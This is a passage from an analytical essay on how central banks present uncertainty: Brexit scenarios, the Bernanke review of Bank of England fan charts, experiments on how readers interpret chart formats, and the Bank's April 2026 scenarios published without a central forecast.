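The first of Carney's two defences was that Parliament's Treasury Committee had requested the analysis in June 2018. When he reminded MPs of this, the chair agreed, "We asked for it." Carney added that the Bank had worked on such scenarios for about two years without volunteering them. It had said only that its 2017 stress test was severe enough to cover a disorderly exit. This convincingly answers the claim that the Bank sought publicity.

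The second was that banks must be ready for bad outcomes, however unlikely. Carney said the disorderly branch was meant to reassure people by showing that banks could survive even that. Its harsh assumptions were justified in a test of banks but not in a comparison of a deal with no deal. Yet the Bank invited that comparison by drawing all four branches together in its main chart, just before MPs were due to vote on the deal. The deal branches assumed that firms and ports would have time to prepare, while the disorderly branch assumed chaos at the border and several other misfortunes, so the gap between them exaggerated the value of the deal itself. An appendix had a fairer comparison, in which Britain moves to WTO rules after a transition period, and Carney suggested that sceptical MPs start from there.

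### Which differences in presentation mattered

The Bank's disclaimers were earlier, clearer and more frequent than the Treasury's, but journalists still used the word "forecast". They were better at keeping the label "worst case". In *Brexit*, an article in The Independent, Baynes (2019) wrote of a "worst case forecast", which is the wrong noun but still warns readers that the outcome is extreme. The label did not always prevent confusion, however. BBC News' *No-deal recession less severe now, says central bank boss* mentioned the worst case and then said that a disorderly exit "will now probably see the economy shrink by 5.5%".

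The Treasury's choice of scenarios probably did more harm than its buried disclaimer. It published a "cautious" scenario and a severe one but nothing milder, so even an attentive reader would have concluded that a recession was the mildest possible outcome. A third scenario, in which uncertainty faded within months and the Bank of England cut rates, would have been closer to what followed. It would also have made it much harder to claim that "at least half a million jobs" would be lost. The Treasury could also have given changes from current levels. Ministers could then have used its figures to say that house prices after two years would be about the same as today if Britain voted to leave, instead of 10% higher if it voted to remain.

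## The proposal to replace fan charts with scenarios, and experiments on readers

The Bank of England treated its Brexit scenarios as a special exercise. Its quarterly monetary policy reports normally centred on a single forecast with fan charts around it. According to the Economics Observatory, the Bank failed to foresee a surge in inflation that reached 11.1%. The Bank then asked Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) recommended that the Bank drop the fan charts, give the central forecast less weight and regularly publish scenarios.

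Bernanke's harshest criticism was of the Bank's outdated software and models, rather than the accuracy of its forecasts. The forecasts had become much worse, but so had those of the six central banks with which he compared it. Coroneo found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors. Bernanke's proposals on communication addressed a different problem, which was that people could learn little about the Bank's thinking from one central path.

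### The case against the fan charts

To draw a fan chart, the Bank starts with the errors in its own forecasts since 2004, giving less weight to those of 2020. Its Monetary Policy Committee, whose nine members set interest rates, can then widen or narrow the fan, or tilt it if the risks seem greater on one side. Bernanke sat in on the committee's meetings and concluded that these adjustments had little or no basis in data, so the charts gave "a false sense of precision".

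The committee also adjusts the chart for each variable separately. If it tilts the inflation chart upwards because energy may become more expensive, the charts for growth and unemployment should usually change too, since energy prices affect all three. Linking the charts properly would take hundreds of model runs with different combinations of shocks, which Bernanke thought impractical.

The charts don't seem to have made up for these flaws by teaching the public how uncertain forecasts are. Most of the people he interviewed from the media and financial markets thought the charts did little to communicate this, and news reports rarely showed them.

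He also wanted the Bank to stop publishing mean forecasts, because staff calculate them from the width and tilt of the fan. In February 2011, the mode and the mean were on opposite sides of the target. Under his proposal, readers would have learned only that the risks were tilted upwards. Each report would replace the charts with a section giving the record of past forecast errors, the reasons for recent ones and a description of the main risks in words.

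Bernanke's criticism of the committee's adjustments is convincing, but it applies more to how the Bank drew its charts than to fan charts in general. A central bank could draw the fan from past errors alone, which he called a defensible first step. Such a fan would reflect the forecaster's record, though it would not widen when the economy became riskier.

### A forecast that doubles as a signal

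The central forecast has a different weakness. It assumes that the Bank's interest rate will follow the path financial markets expect, whether or not the committee intends that path. Traders have learned to read the forecast as an indirect signal about policy.

Suppose markets expect the interest rate to stay at 4%, and on that path the Bank projects inflation of 2.6% in two years, above its 2% target. The committee's job is to bring inflation back to target, so traders infer that it will probably raise rates further than they had expected. If each extra percentage point on rates lowers inflation by 0.4 points, the forecast implies rates 1.5 points higher (0.6 ÷ 0.4). A household that sees the same forecast may conclude that the Bank expects to miss its target, although the committee may expect neither 2.6% inflation nor a 4% interest rate. Once traders act on their inference, market rates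 rise and the assumption behind the forecast is out of date.

This happened in November 2022, when the Bank's main forecast showed a long recession. The forecast was based on the interest rates that markets expected, which were probably higher than the committee expected, and those high rates caused much of the projected slump. At the press conference the governor, Andrew Bailey, pointed to a second projection with constant interest rates, in which the recession was "much shallower". He added that the committee's view of the right path was nearer to constant rates than to the market's path.

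Bernanke found a similar problem with the Bank's assumption that the government would do only what it had already announced. In February 2021 the Bank projected high unemployment because it had to assume that the pandemic wage-support scheme would end, although most people expected the government to extend it. In August 2022 it projected a long recession because it assumed that households would get no further help with energy bills, which few people believed. CBO's baseline makes the same kind of assumption, but CBO, unlike the Bank, needs a fixed benchmark to estimate the cost of proposed legislation.

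The interest-rate signal has also become harder to read. In the past decade the Bank has faced larger shocks, and it has often published forecasts in which inflation returns to target so slowly that traders cannot tell whether the committee wants a different path for interest rates or is just being patient. The market path the Bank uses also has technical flaws. Market rates include compensation for risk. The Bank averages them over a period that starts four weeks before the policy meeting and usually ends one week before it, so they can be out of date. They are also closer to a mean, while the Bank's forecast is a mode.

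An obvious solution is for the committee to publish the path it expects to follow, as the central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand do. Staff at those banks told Bernanke that people treat the published paths as forecasts, not promises, and that market expectations sometimes differ from the paths. He still left this option for later because it would be such a large change.

For now, he recommended that the Bank give less prominence to the forecast based on market rates and warn readers clearly whenever the committee did not believe an assumption. He advised against quietly adjusting another part of the forecast to offset an assumption the committee disliked. That would bring the published figures closer to the committee's real view, but traders would draw the wrong conclusion about interest rates.

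### What Bernanke wanted from scenarios

The proposed scenarios would provide some of the information that a central forecast lacks. A single forecast does not show what would have happened under a different policy, so readers cannot tell why the committee chose the one it did. Projections with two or three interest-rate paths would let them compare the outcomes. Other scenarios would show the effect of a risk that worried the committee, such as a jump in energy prices, or of a mistake in its view of the economy, such as underestimating how far unemployment could fall before wages rose rapidly.

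Bernanke preferred risk scenarios in which interest rates respond, because people could then learn how the Bank tends to react and so anticipate its decisions. A scenario without a response is simpler to produce but overstates the damage. He also wanted staff to rerun old forecasts with the actual energy prices and interest rates. Any remaining error would come from the model or the committee's judgment.

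Bernanke expected the committee to use more scenarios than it published. Publishing too many could confuse the public, so members would pick the ones most relevant to the current decision, and the set could change every quarter. The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of his recommendations. He warned that this would take time, partly because the Bank's software made alternative scenarios hard to produce.

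### The replies

Aikman and Barwell, in *The Bernanke Review*, collected 28 short essays by economists who follow the Bank, many of whom had worked there or served on the committee. Most who discussed scenarios wanted more of them, but many also wanted to keep the fan charts.

Several people thought Bernanke had been unfair in calling the fan charts ad hoc. Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, replied that there are a huge number of possible scenarios, so choosing a few is "even more ad hoc". Shamik Dhar, an investment economist who once worked on the Bank's forecast, blamed the way the Bank had used the charts. He quoted Erik Britton, who helped to design them, as saying that a tool is hardly to blame when people use it for the wrong job.

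David Aikman argued in his own essay that an advantage of fan charts is that people can check them. If the 70% band is right, about 70% of outcomes should fall inside it over a long period, and the Bank used to run this test routinely. He could not see how anyone would hold the committee to account in the same way for its choice of scenarios. This is a serious problem, because a committee that publishes an adverse scenario each quarter will eventually be able to point to one that came true.

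Richard Barwell was more concerned about interest-rate decisions. In standard theory, the committee should base them on the mean rather than the mode. If the risks to inflation lean upwards, it should set policy so that the most likely outcome is slightly below target. Without a mean forecast, Barwell wrote, outsiders would know the direction of that adjustment but not its size, and they could not work it out from a handful of scenarios. Bernanke would answer that estimates of the mean were never reliable. Barwell acknowledged that the mean is extremely hard to estimate, but thought that having to produce a figure made the committee think about what matters.

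Critics also disagreed about where readers would look. Goodhart expected the public, politicians and journalists to go on looking at the middle path and ignore the scenarios on either side, as they had ignored the fan. He argued that they want certainty and someone to blame if things go wrong. He had considered the idea of an even number of scenarios with none in the middle, but thought it would cause "such a howl of rage" that it was politically impossible. Two years later, the Bank did publish scenarios without a central forecast. DeAnne Julius, another former committee member, worried instead that the media would choose the most eye-catching scenario. Coverage of the ECB's scenarios in March 2022 gives both views some support, since some reports led with the baseline and others with the worst case.

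David Hendry and John Muellbauer, both Oxford economists, cared more about the quality of the model. A model that was reliable under past conditions may fail under the new ones a scenario assumes. In that case, they wrote, the scenario is "often worse than useless". They wanted the Bank to use past data to check whether its equations had stayed stable when policy changed, and to publish only one or a very small number of scenarios that passed. Their objection is especially strong because Bernanke had just found serious faults in the Bank's main model. But it also applies to the central forecast, because staff produce it with the same tools.

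Chris Giles, an economics commentator at the Financial Times, called the review "worse than a missed opportunity" because it did not recommend that the Bank publish its own interest-rate path. He predicted that journalists would ask which path would bring inflation to 2%, and that the Bank would avoid answering. Barwell found it very hard to imagine the Bank publishing rate paths for unlikely scenarios while refusing to publish one for the outcome it thought most likely.

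Others defended Bernanke's caution. Goodhart thought an official rate path would make people focus even more on the central projection. Adrian Pagan, an Australian econometrician, said that when Australia's central bank had suggested a likely path, people began to treat it as what would happen and based decisions on it. Peter Westaway noted that firms, households and investors already act on the market path. If the Bank assumed a different one, it would also have to assume that the exchange rate and share prices jumped on the day of publication. Aikman and Barwell (2026), in *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers*, list the rate path among the main questions the review left open.

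Bernanke's use of the word "scenario" also caused some confusion. Aikman and Dhar noted that his examples mostly vary one assumption or parameter at a time, which is sensitivity analysis. Dhar thought a scenario should combine several changes into a plausible story that is very different from the central forecast. Ben Nabarro, an economist at the bank Citi, feared that scenarios of either kind would let committee members avoid hard questions about strategy, because each member could emphasize a different scenario instead of admitting that they disagreed about policy.

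Kate Barker, who sat on the committee from 2001 to 2010, came closest to a compromise. She agreed that the existing fan charts had probably outlived their usefulness. They lumped all kinds of uncertainty together, and while she was on the committee it never seemed right to say that the outlook had become less uncertain. But she thought scenarios were poorly suited to showing uncertainty about how a past shock will work through the economy, and that a redesigned fan chart could show it well. She also wanted the central path to remain the focus of the committee's work. Alan Taylor, a later member, has also defended the central forecast. In 2026 the economist Stephen Millard proposed a similar division, with fan charts for general uncertainty and scenarios for specific risks.

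That division seems sensible, because a fan chart shows how likely bad outcomes are and a scenario shows how such an outcome might come about. But neither Bernanke nor his critics had much evidence about how ordinary readers interpret the two formats. Sushil Wadhwani, another contributor, observed that only "a tiny fraction of the British population" reads the Bank's publications.

### How people read six kinds of chart

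*Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), a Bank of England working paper published two years after the review, tested several formats directly. The first part involved 300 people representative of the British public and 75 experts, including doctoral students in economics, financial journalists and central bank staff. Each person looked at five charts of invented inflation data and answered questions about them, with a bonus for correct answers.

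The six formats in the published results were a bare point forecast, a fan chart with 70% and 90% bands, a range covering 99% of outcomes, a dot plot of nine forecasters' predictions, a box-and-whisker plot, and a "speedometer" with a dial that points to the most likely value and coloured segments that give the probabilities of others. The table shows results for the public, except in the last column:

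| Format | Ease of understanding (1–7) | Found the most likely value | Found the probability of a given range | Experts who found that probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 5.2 | 80% | – | – |
| Fan chart | 4.4 | 79% | 50% | 80% |
| Range | 4.0 | 81% | 17% | 6% |
| Dot plot | 4.2 | 78% | – | – |
| Box-and-whisker plot | 3.9 | 74% | 42% | 29% |
| Speedometer | 3.5 | 86% | 42% | 65% |

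The dashes mark formats that do not contain the information. For a point forecast or a dot plot, nearly all the experts correctly answered that one cannot tell the probability, but more than three-quarters of the public chose a specific probability.

The public also tended to mistake precision for certainty. When McMahon and colleagues asked how much uncertainty a point forecast alone showed, half of these respondents correctly said they could not tell, while the other half thought it showed little. With dot plots, many people similarly mistook agreement among forecasters for a sign that the outcome was fairly certain.

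Fan charts corrected part of this. They increased the uncertainty people perceived by about half a point on a five-point scale, and raised the share who understood that outcomes near the central line were more likely than distant ones from 54% to 68%. They did not make the central forecast significantly harder to find. This is good evidence that fan charts are not too complicated for the public, although half of the participants still could not read a probability from one.

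Fan charts did no better than point forecasts on another question, which is closer to the confusion between a projection and a prediction. Participants had to say whether inflation would "definitely" or only "most likely" rise, fall or stay the same. About 70% chose the right "most likely" answer with a point forecast, and 68% with a fan chart.

McMahon and colleagues conclude that fan charts performed best overall. For the public, that conclusion depends partly on how much weight popularity gets. The speedometer was slightly ahead on all three combined accuracy scores, but people found it the hardest format to understand, and experts disliked it even more than the public did.

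### Beliefs after a missed forecast

The second part of the study deals with what happens when a forecast turns out wrong. The paper reports 1,600 participants, but this appears to count about 800 people twice, because each completed two rounds. In one round they saw point forecasts from a fictional central bank, and in the other they saw fan charts with either a 70% or a 90% band.

Each round had four stages. Participants forecast inflation after seeing 12 years of past data, and could revise their forecasts after seeing the central bank's. They then learned the actual inflation rate for the first forecast year, which differed from the bank's projection, and finally saw an updated forecast. McMahon and colleagues generated the data from an economic model, so the central bank's forecasts were the best possible and its fan charts had exactly the right width.

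| What participants had just seen | Share within 0.5 points of the best forecast for the final year |
|---|---|
| Past inflation and past forecasts | 65% |
| The central bank's forecast | 90% |
| Actual inflation, which missed the forecast | 65% |
| The central bank's updated forecast | 84% |

A single miss therefore cancelled the whole effect of the first forecast, even though that forecast was as good as possible. The updated forecast brought most people back, but not quite all.

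The damage depended on the kind of miss. Suppose the central bank forecasts inflation of 3% this year and 2% two years later. If inflation this year turns out to be 2.5%, the miss is "lucky", because inflation is already closer to 2%. If it turns out to be 3.5%, the miss is the same size but "unlucky". Large, unlucky misses on the high side did the most harm, and fan charts helped most in that case. The next table shows how much further people were from the best forecast, on average, with a fan chart than with a point forecast. A negative figure means that people were closer with the fan chart.

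| Situation | Both rounds (percentage points) | First round only (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| After the central bank's forecast | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| After a miss of any kind | −0.01 (unclear) | +0.02 (unclear) |
| After an unlucky miss | −0.05 | 0.00 (unclear) |
| After a large unlucky miss | −0.12 | −0.06 (unclear) |
| After a large unlucky miss on the high side | −0.25 | −0.15 |

"Unclear" means the difference could easily be due to chance. The first-round figures come from half as many observations, but they allow a cleaner comparison because nobody had yet seen the other format. Someone who sees a fan chart first may still be thinking about uncertainty when they read the point forecast in the next round.

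McMahon and colleagues describe fan charts as an insurance policy. The central bank accepts a small disadvantage at first, because people follow a fan chart slightly less closely than a point forecast, but it benefits if the forecast later goes badly wrong. They put the benefit at about five times the initial disadvantage (0.26 against 0.05 percentage points). The ratio is about eight using the figures for both rounds, and three using those for the first round alone.

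Whether fan charts are worth using depends on how often bad misses happen. Suppose that fan charts make no difference after other kinds of miss, and that being close to the forecast matters equally before and after a miss. Fan charts would then be worth using if more than about one forecast in eight ended in a large unlucky miss on the high side, or more than one in three using the first-round figures. Averaged over all the misses in the experiment, fan charts had no clear effect. After 2021 many central banks had several large misses in a row on the high side, so fan charts might have been valuable then.

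The evidence that the benefit lasts is weaker. McMahon and colleagues conclude that it persists after the central bank updates its forecast, but the difference between the formats after the update was small and could have been due to chance.

Fan charts also made people slightly less overconfident. Participants had to choose bounds that would "almost certainly include the true value". Between 65% and 75% of them gave a range narrower than 1.25 percentage points, the width of the middle half of past inflation rates. Fan charts widened the ranges by only about 0.07 points on average, and charts that showed the 90% band widened them by about 0.12 points. The payment scheme may explain some of the narrowness, since participants earned more for a narrow range that turned out to be right.

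The study is a useful reply to Bernanke, but it does not address much of his case. He had complained that the committee adjusted its fan charts without good evidence, while the charts in the experiment were correct by design. He had also said that few people ever saw the charts, but the participants were paid to look at them. Most importantly, the experiment compares fan charts with point forecasts alone, whereas Bernanke wanted to replace fan charts with a record of past errors, a written account of the risks and some scenarios. Any of these might provide the same protection as fan charts.

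Earlier studies had found only the initial drawback of showing uncertainty. Ryan Rholes, who co-wrote the new study, published experiments with Luba Petersen in 2021 and 2022, and Olena Kostyshyna and Petersen surveyed households for a 2023 Bank of Canada paper. According to McMahon and colleagues, all three found that people's expectations stay closer to a point forecast than to one that shows a range of outcomes. A central bank that wants to influence expectations might therefore decide to hide the uncertainty, even though people can follow a forecast closely without understanding it.

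### What stories do to judgment

An early experiment supports Morgan's warning that adding detail to a scenario makes it seem more probable. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the probability of events in the following year. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another considered a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second.

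The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because relations are also suspended in every future in which both things happen. The invasion only gave people a reason to imagine the suspension. An economic scenario may have the same effect. Readers may find it far-fetched that inflation could reach 5.3%, but easier to believe once the scenario describes a war that damages gas facilities and workers who then demand higher pay.

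Paul Schoemaker, who studies business strategy, argued in 1993 that this bias can be useful in scenarios because it counteracts overconfidence. People usually consider too narrow a range of outcomes, and a vivid story can make them take a neglected possibility seriously. The narrow ranges that participants gave in the inflation experiment suggest considerable overconfidence.

However, Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal reported in 2019 that optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can worsen people's forecasts of product demand and their decisions about how much to produce. Forecasting sales is a different task from interpreting a central bank's report, so the result is only a reason to suspect that scenarios may have drawbacks as well as benefits.

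No published experiment appears to have tested how readers interpret a central bank's scenarios. McMahon and colleagues say the current version of their paper does not cover scenarios, but they may already have some of the data. Their 375 participants each saw five charts, for a total of 1,875 viewings, and the published analysis uses only 1,132 of these. The appendix also contains questions about charts that combine a baseline with a scenario.

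One of those questions asks participants what such a chart is meant to convey, which is almost exactly what central banks need to know. Participants can tick any of several statements. One is that the scenario's outcomes will definitely occur if the event happens. Others are that those outcomes are only the most likely ones in that case, and that possibly neither the scenario nor the baseline will come true.

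## Publishing scenarios without a central forecast

Some central banks began publishing scenarios in place of a central forecast before anyone had tested how readers would interpret them. The Bank of Canada did so in April 2025, while US tariffs were changing from week to week. In the first of its two scenarios, negotiations removed most of the new tariffs but uncertainty remained high. Growth weakened for a time, and inflation stayed around the 2% target. In the second, a long trade war pushed Canada into recession in 2025, and inflation rose above 3% the following year.

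There were only two scenarios, so neither was in the middle. In July 2025 the bank published three, in which tariffs stayed the same, rose or fell. The first looked much like a baseline, though the bank did not call it one. In October the bank thought the effects of the tariffs had become somewhat clearer, so it returned to a base case, with growth of 1.2% in 2025 and 1.1% in 2026.

The Bank of England took a similar step in 2026. In February it had expected inflation to fall to its 2% target in April, but war in the Middle East then pushed up energy prices. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) of 30 April contained three scenarios, named A, B and C, and no central projection. The market news service Newsquawk had expected a new central projection, possibly with alternatives beside it.

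Taylor (2026) could cite only one recent precedent for publishing scenarios without a central forecast when he gave the speech *Central reservations* that June as a member of the Monetary Policy Committee. In May 2020, early in the pandemic, the Bank replaced its central projection with a single "illustrative scenario". That scenario was still the committee's best guess, whereas none of the three scenarios from April 2026 was.

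### What the three scenarios assumed

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price at its peak (dollars a barrel) | 108 | 108 | 130 |
| Oil price in mid-2029 | 72 | 81 | 92 |
| Gas price at its peak (pence per therm) | 114 | 114 | 211 |
| Gas price in mid-2029 | about 60 | 86 | 104 |
| Household saving | Higher than usual after such a shock | As usual | As usual |
| Second-round effects | None | Modest | Strong and persistent |
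| Peak inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Inflation in mid-2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Peak unemployment | 5.6% | 5.5% | 5.7% |

In Scenario A, oil and gas prices follow futures markets, as in the Bank's usual projections. The Bank saw a risk that those markets were underestimating the disruption to supply, so Scenario B follows futures prices for only six months. After that, it uses the average of futures prices and prices held at their six-month level. The oil price ends at $72 in A and $81 in B, which implies that the six-month price is about $90.

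Scenario C assumes a larger and much longer disruption. Taylor said staff set its energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile of the distribution implied by option prices. As with the ECB's severe scenario, this percentile is not the probability of the scenario as a whole.

The scenarios also differ in how people react. When energy bills rise, households usually save less for a while, so their spending falls by less than their real income. In A, years of high inflation have made households cautious, and they cut spending by more than past experience would suggest. Weak demand then makes it hard for workers to win higher pay and for firms to raise prices, so there are no second-round effects. In B, people expect higher inflation for a short time and get slightly larger pay rises, which add about 0.2 percentage points to inflation in the second year. In C, people also come to expect higher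 inflation in the long run, and private-sector pay is growing by 4.6% a year in mid-2027, compared with 3.4% in B.

Scenarios A and B are almost identical for the rest of 2026. Inflation peaks at a little over 3.5% in both because energy prices are the same at first. But by mid-2028, inflation is 1.5% in A and 2.0% in B, so a committee that expected A would have a much stronger case for cutting interest rates.

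### Which interest rates go with which branch

All three branches use the interest rate path that financial markets implied in April, which rises from 3.75% to a peak of 4.2% in 2027. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, April 2026* (2026) reports that the median respondent in a survey of market participants expected no change in the rate that year. The shared path was therefore probably higher than most investors expected, and a path that is too high lowers projected inflation in every branch.

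Staff also used policy rules to estimate how rates might respond in each scenario. The rules differ mainly in how they treat energy. One responds to total inflation, so it raises rates a good deal. Another excludes the direct effect of energy prices. A third is based on the later period when energy prices are falling again, and it tends to give the lowest rates.

For A and B, the rules mostly implied little more tightening than had already happened in markets, where rates for the next three years had risen by an average of 0.55 percentage points since February. Bailey (2026), in *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, noted that in February markets had expected cuts of about 0.4 points during the year, so cancelling those cuts would provide most of the response. For C, staff's illustrative path had rates rising to about 5.25% by early 2027, which would lower the peak in inflation but weaken output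 and raise the risk of a recession.

Scenario C therefore has two versions, and inflation peaks at 6.2% in the one where interest rates go no higher than 4.2%. Kelso's Sky News article, *Bank of England sounds warning of interest rate hikes ahead* (2026), mixed up the two versions by opening with inflation of 6.2% and interest rates of 5.25%, as if both would happen together. The next sentence did stress that the numbers were "not a forecast".

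The rules also assume that policymakers know which scenario is coming. Even if they did, they could disagree about what to do. Staff calculated that, in the same scenario, a policymaker who cared only about inflation would choose higher rates than one who also gave some weight to output.

### Two changes at once

Taylor's main complaint about the design was that energy prices and second-round effects both become worse from A to B and from B to C. Readers cannot tell how much of the difference in inflation comes from each. He set out the possible combinations in a grid, with energy prices in the rows and second-round effects in the columns:

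| Energy prices | No new second-round effects | The Bank's usual judgment | Stronger second-round effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures prices | Scenario A | Scenario T | – |
| More persistent shock | – | Scenario B | Scenario M |
| Adverse shock | – | – | Scenario C |

The three published scenarios are on the diagonal. Scenario T, for "traditional", combines A's energy prices with the Bank's usual judgment about second-round effects, and its inflation path lies between those of A and B. Scenario M, which Taylor took from a speech by his colleague Megan Greene, combines B's energy prices with wages and prices that react about as strongly as in C. The other four cells have no names, but Taylor's charts include rough estimates for them.

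Taylor also put the problem as a formula. A forecast *F* depends on data assumptions *D*, such as the oil price, and on the model *M*, including how strongly wages react to inflation. For small changes:

d*F* = *f*<sub>D</sub> d*D* + *f*<sub>M</sub> d*M*

The first term is the effect of changing the assumptions, and the second is the effect of changing the model. Someone who compares B with C sees only their sum.

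The Bank's figures allow a partial separation, because its table gives the direct contribution of fuel and household energy bills to inflation:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, mid-2027 (%) | 2.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| Direct contribution of energy (points) | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Everything else (points) | 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Inflation, mid-2028 (%) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
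| Direct contribution of energy (points) | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Everything else (points) | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

In mid-2027, inflation is 2.4 points higher in C than in B, and energy bills directly account for half of the gap. A year later the gap is only 0.9 points, but it would be 1.3 points if energy prices were not by then lowering inflation more in C than in B. "Everything else" still combines second-round effects with the indirect effects of energy, such as more expensive food, so the table cannot fully replace the missing cells.

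The grid also leaves out household saving, which differs between Scenarios A and B and is neither an energy price nor a second-round effect.

The missing combinations matter because the Bank responds differently to each kind of inflation. It usually tolerates the direct effects of energy prices, which tend to pass before higher interest rates can do much, but it tries to prevent second-round effects. In the bottom-left cell, with an adverse energy shock and no second-round effects, inflation would be high but the Bank might have little reason to raise rates. In the top-right cell, energy prices would fall back while wages and other prices kept rising, so the Bank would have a strong reason to act even though inflation might never reach 6%. Readers who see only the published set could conclude that the case for higher rates depends only on how expensive energy becomes.

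The Bank could answer that these corners are unlikely, because its committee judged that larger and longer energy shocks cause stronger second-round effects. Taylor conceded that the diagonal might be "not a choice but an inevitability". In his calculations for all nine cells, second-round effects make little difference in the first year and matter mainly in the second and third. By November 2026 energy prices were much higher, and there was still little sign of second-round effects. That looks more like the bottom-left cell than the diagonal, but such effects can take one to three years to appear, so it is too early to say.

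### The baseline that readers supply

Taylor objected more broadly to leaving out the central forecast. "Even if one takes out the central forecast, it is still there", he said, because staff can only build an alternative by changing something in a reference case. If the reference case is wrong, every scenario derived from it will be too. He also warned that if a central bank does not state a central view, "others will fill the vacuum".

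His first argument is more convincing about how staff calculate scenarios than about what they believe. A model needs a starting point, but it does not have to be the most likely outcome, as CBO's baseline shows. The Bank, however, did have something close to a central view, at least for the near term. Bailey told reporters on the day of publication that the Bank expected inflation of just over 3½% at the end of 2026. The minutes also refer to a longer path that the report did not contain. In his statement, Taylor put most weight on outcomes between Scenario A and "the path with standard treatment", which he named Scenario T and did not publish until June.

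Readers soon picked a central forecast themselves, as he expected. TMGM's *BoE*, a broker's summary of research by the Singaporean bank DBS, calls the scenario with oil at about $108 and manageable second-round effects "the baseline". That description fits Scenario B, the middle of the three. TMGM also describes an "optimistic scenario" on one side of it and a prolonged conflict on the other.

Goodhart warned in Aikman and Barwell's collection in 2024 that readers would focus on the middle path. He wrote that with an even number of scenarios, the Bank could either suggest probabilities or leave readers to judge for themselves, which readers would not like. Taylor cited him in June when arguing for a more flexible number of scenarios.

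Committee members had given readers some reason to choose the middle one. Each of the nine explained their vote in the minutes:

| Committee members | View of the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Bailey, Breeden, Lombardelli | Most weight on B |
| Ramsden | Equal weight on A and B |
| Taylor | Between A and the path with standard treatment |
| Greene | Possibly between B and C |
| Dhingra | Not strongly attached to any of the three energy paths |
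| Mann | Stronger second-round effects than in the scenarios |
| Pill | Risk of stronger second-round effects in every scenario |

Bailey, who chairs the committee, also cited "the evidence from Scenario B" when explaining at the press conference why rates should stay at 3.75%. Scenario B was the most popular choice, but only three of the nine members clearly preferred it. A later Bank of England staff paper, *Making scenarios add up*, estimated statistical weights for the scenarios.

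A reader who took B as the Bank's baseline would not have been far wrong about inflation, because the traditional path (T) was between A and B, which are never much more than half a percentage point apart in the Bank's table. It would have been a bigger mistake to assume as well that A and C were equally likely alternatives on either side of B. Taylor described A, T and B as all fairly near the middle of the range of possible outcomes, and C as far out in the tail.

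### Why the Bank withheld a forecast

The Bank's stated reason was uncertainty about energy prices and about how people would react to them. It added that recent experience had shown how hard it is to forecast inflation during large and persistent cost shocks, and it cited Bernanke's advice to consider alternative scenarios. According to the minutes, the scenarios were also meant to show that the right interest rate depended on how events unfolded.

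Bailey spoke of "sheer unpredictability" and gave energy prices as an example. Staff had used prices from the 15 working days to 22 April. Oil rose by more than 20% in the eight days between then and publication, so a central projection would already have been out of date when it was published. Earlier in the month, energy prices had fallen by a similar amount in a day after a ceasefire between the United States and Iran was announced.

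Oil had passed $120 on the morning the Bank published its scenarios, above the $108 peak in both Scenario A and Scenario B (Sky News, 2026). Gas, at about 117 pence per therm, was close to the peak assumed in those two scenarios and far below the 211 pence assumed in Scenario C. The Bank's paths are quarterly, so one morning's prices could not rule out any of them, but they show that a scenario's assumptions can become outdated as quickly as a forecast's.

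Uncertainty is a good reason not to rely on a single path, but a weaker reason not to publish one. The ECB kept a baseline alongside its scenarios during the same war, as did Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, that year. Their readers could see which path the others departed from and had no need to treat the middle one as the forecast.

The Riksbank also puts a range of outcomes around its own interest-rate path, and Taylor thought the Bank of England should consider something similar. He answered the objection that the committee's members could never agree on a path by saying that policymakers at the Riksbank and the Federal Reserve surely disagree too.

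A better argument for the April format is that the committee's usual baseline depended on futures prices, which several members thought were too low. Ramsden saw upside risks to them, and Lombardelli considered the energy prices in scenario B more realistic than those in A. A central projection based on futures would have emphasized a path that those members found unconvincing. The committee could have changed the energy assumption instead, but its members would have had to agree on a new one while prices were moving sharply.

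### What markets and the press made of it

In 2024 Goodhart predicted a "howl of rage", but it did not come. Taylor described the reaction as mostly positive, and Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members* reports that former committee members supported the Bank's use of scenarios in uncertain times.

Financial markets moved only a little. Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026) reports that traders cut the number of quarter-point rate rises they expected by year-end from 3 to 2.6, and their estimate of the chance of a June rise from 70% to about 60%. Rabobank's *Bank of England* (2026) attributes the change to Bailey's emphasis on uncertainty. The decision, the vote and the scenarios came out on the same day, so these movements cannot show what effect the format had.

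A survey gives better evidence that professional readers understood the conditions. The Bank asked market participants where they expected its interest rate to be at the end of 2026 in each of the three scenarios. Taylor said their answers showed a clear understanding of how the committee would react and were similar to the rates he had in mind. However, these participants follow the Bank for a living, and the Bank told them which scenario to assume.

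The letters also gave policymakers a shorthand. In May, Swati Dhingra said that rates were probably already high enough to avoid an increase if Scenario B occurred, according to investingLive's *A slew of BOE officials are speaking including BOE head Bailey* (2026). The site described the three scenarios as mild, moderate and severe. Unlike the Bank's letters, the word "moderate" ranks a scenario against the others and suggests that it is the normal one.

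Reuters (2026) published a summary that stayed close to the Bank's wording and accurately labelled A "least inflationary". But it said that the Bank had "produced forecasts for three separate scenarios", and that households in A would prioritize spending, where the Bank had written "saving". Replacing "saving" with "spending" reverses the assumption that keeps second-round effects from appearing in A, and a reader who saw only the inflation figures could not have noticed the mistake.

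### Doubts about consistency

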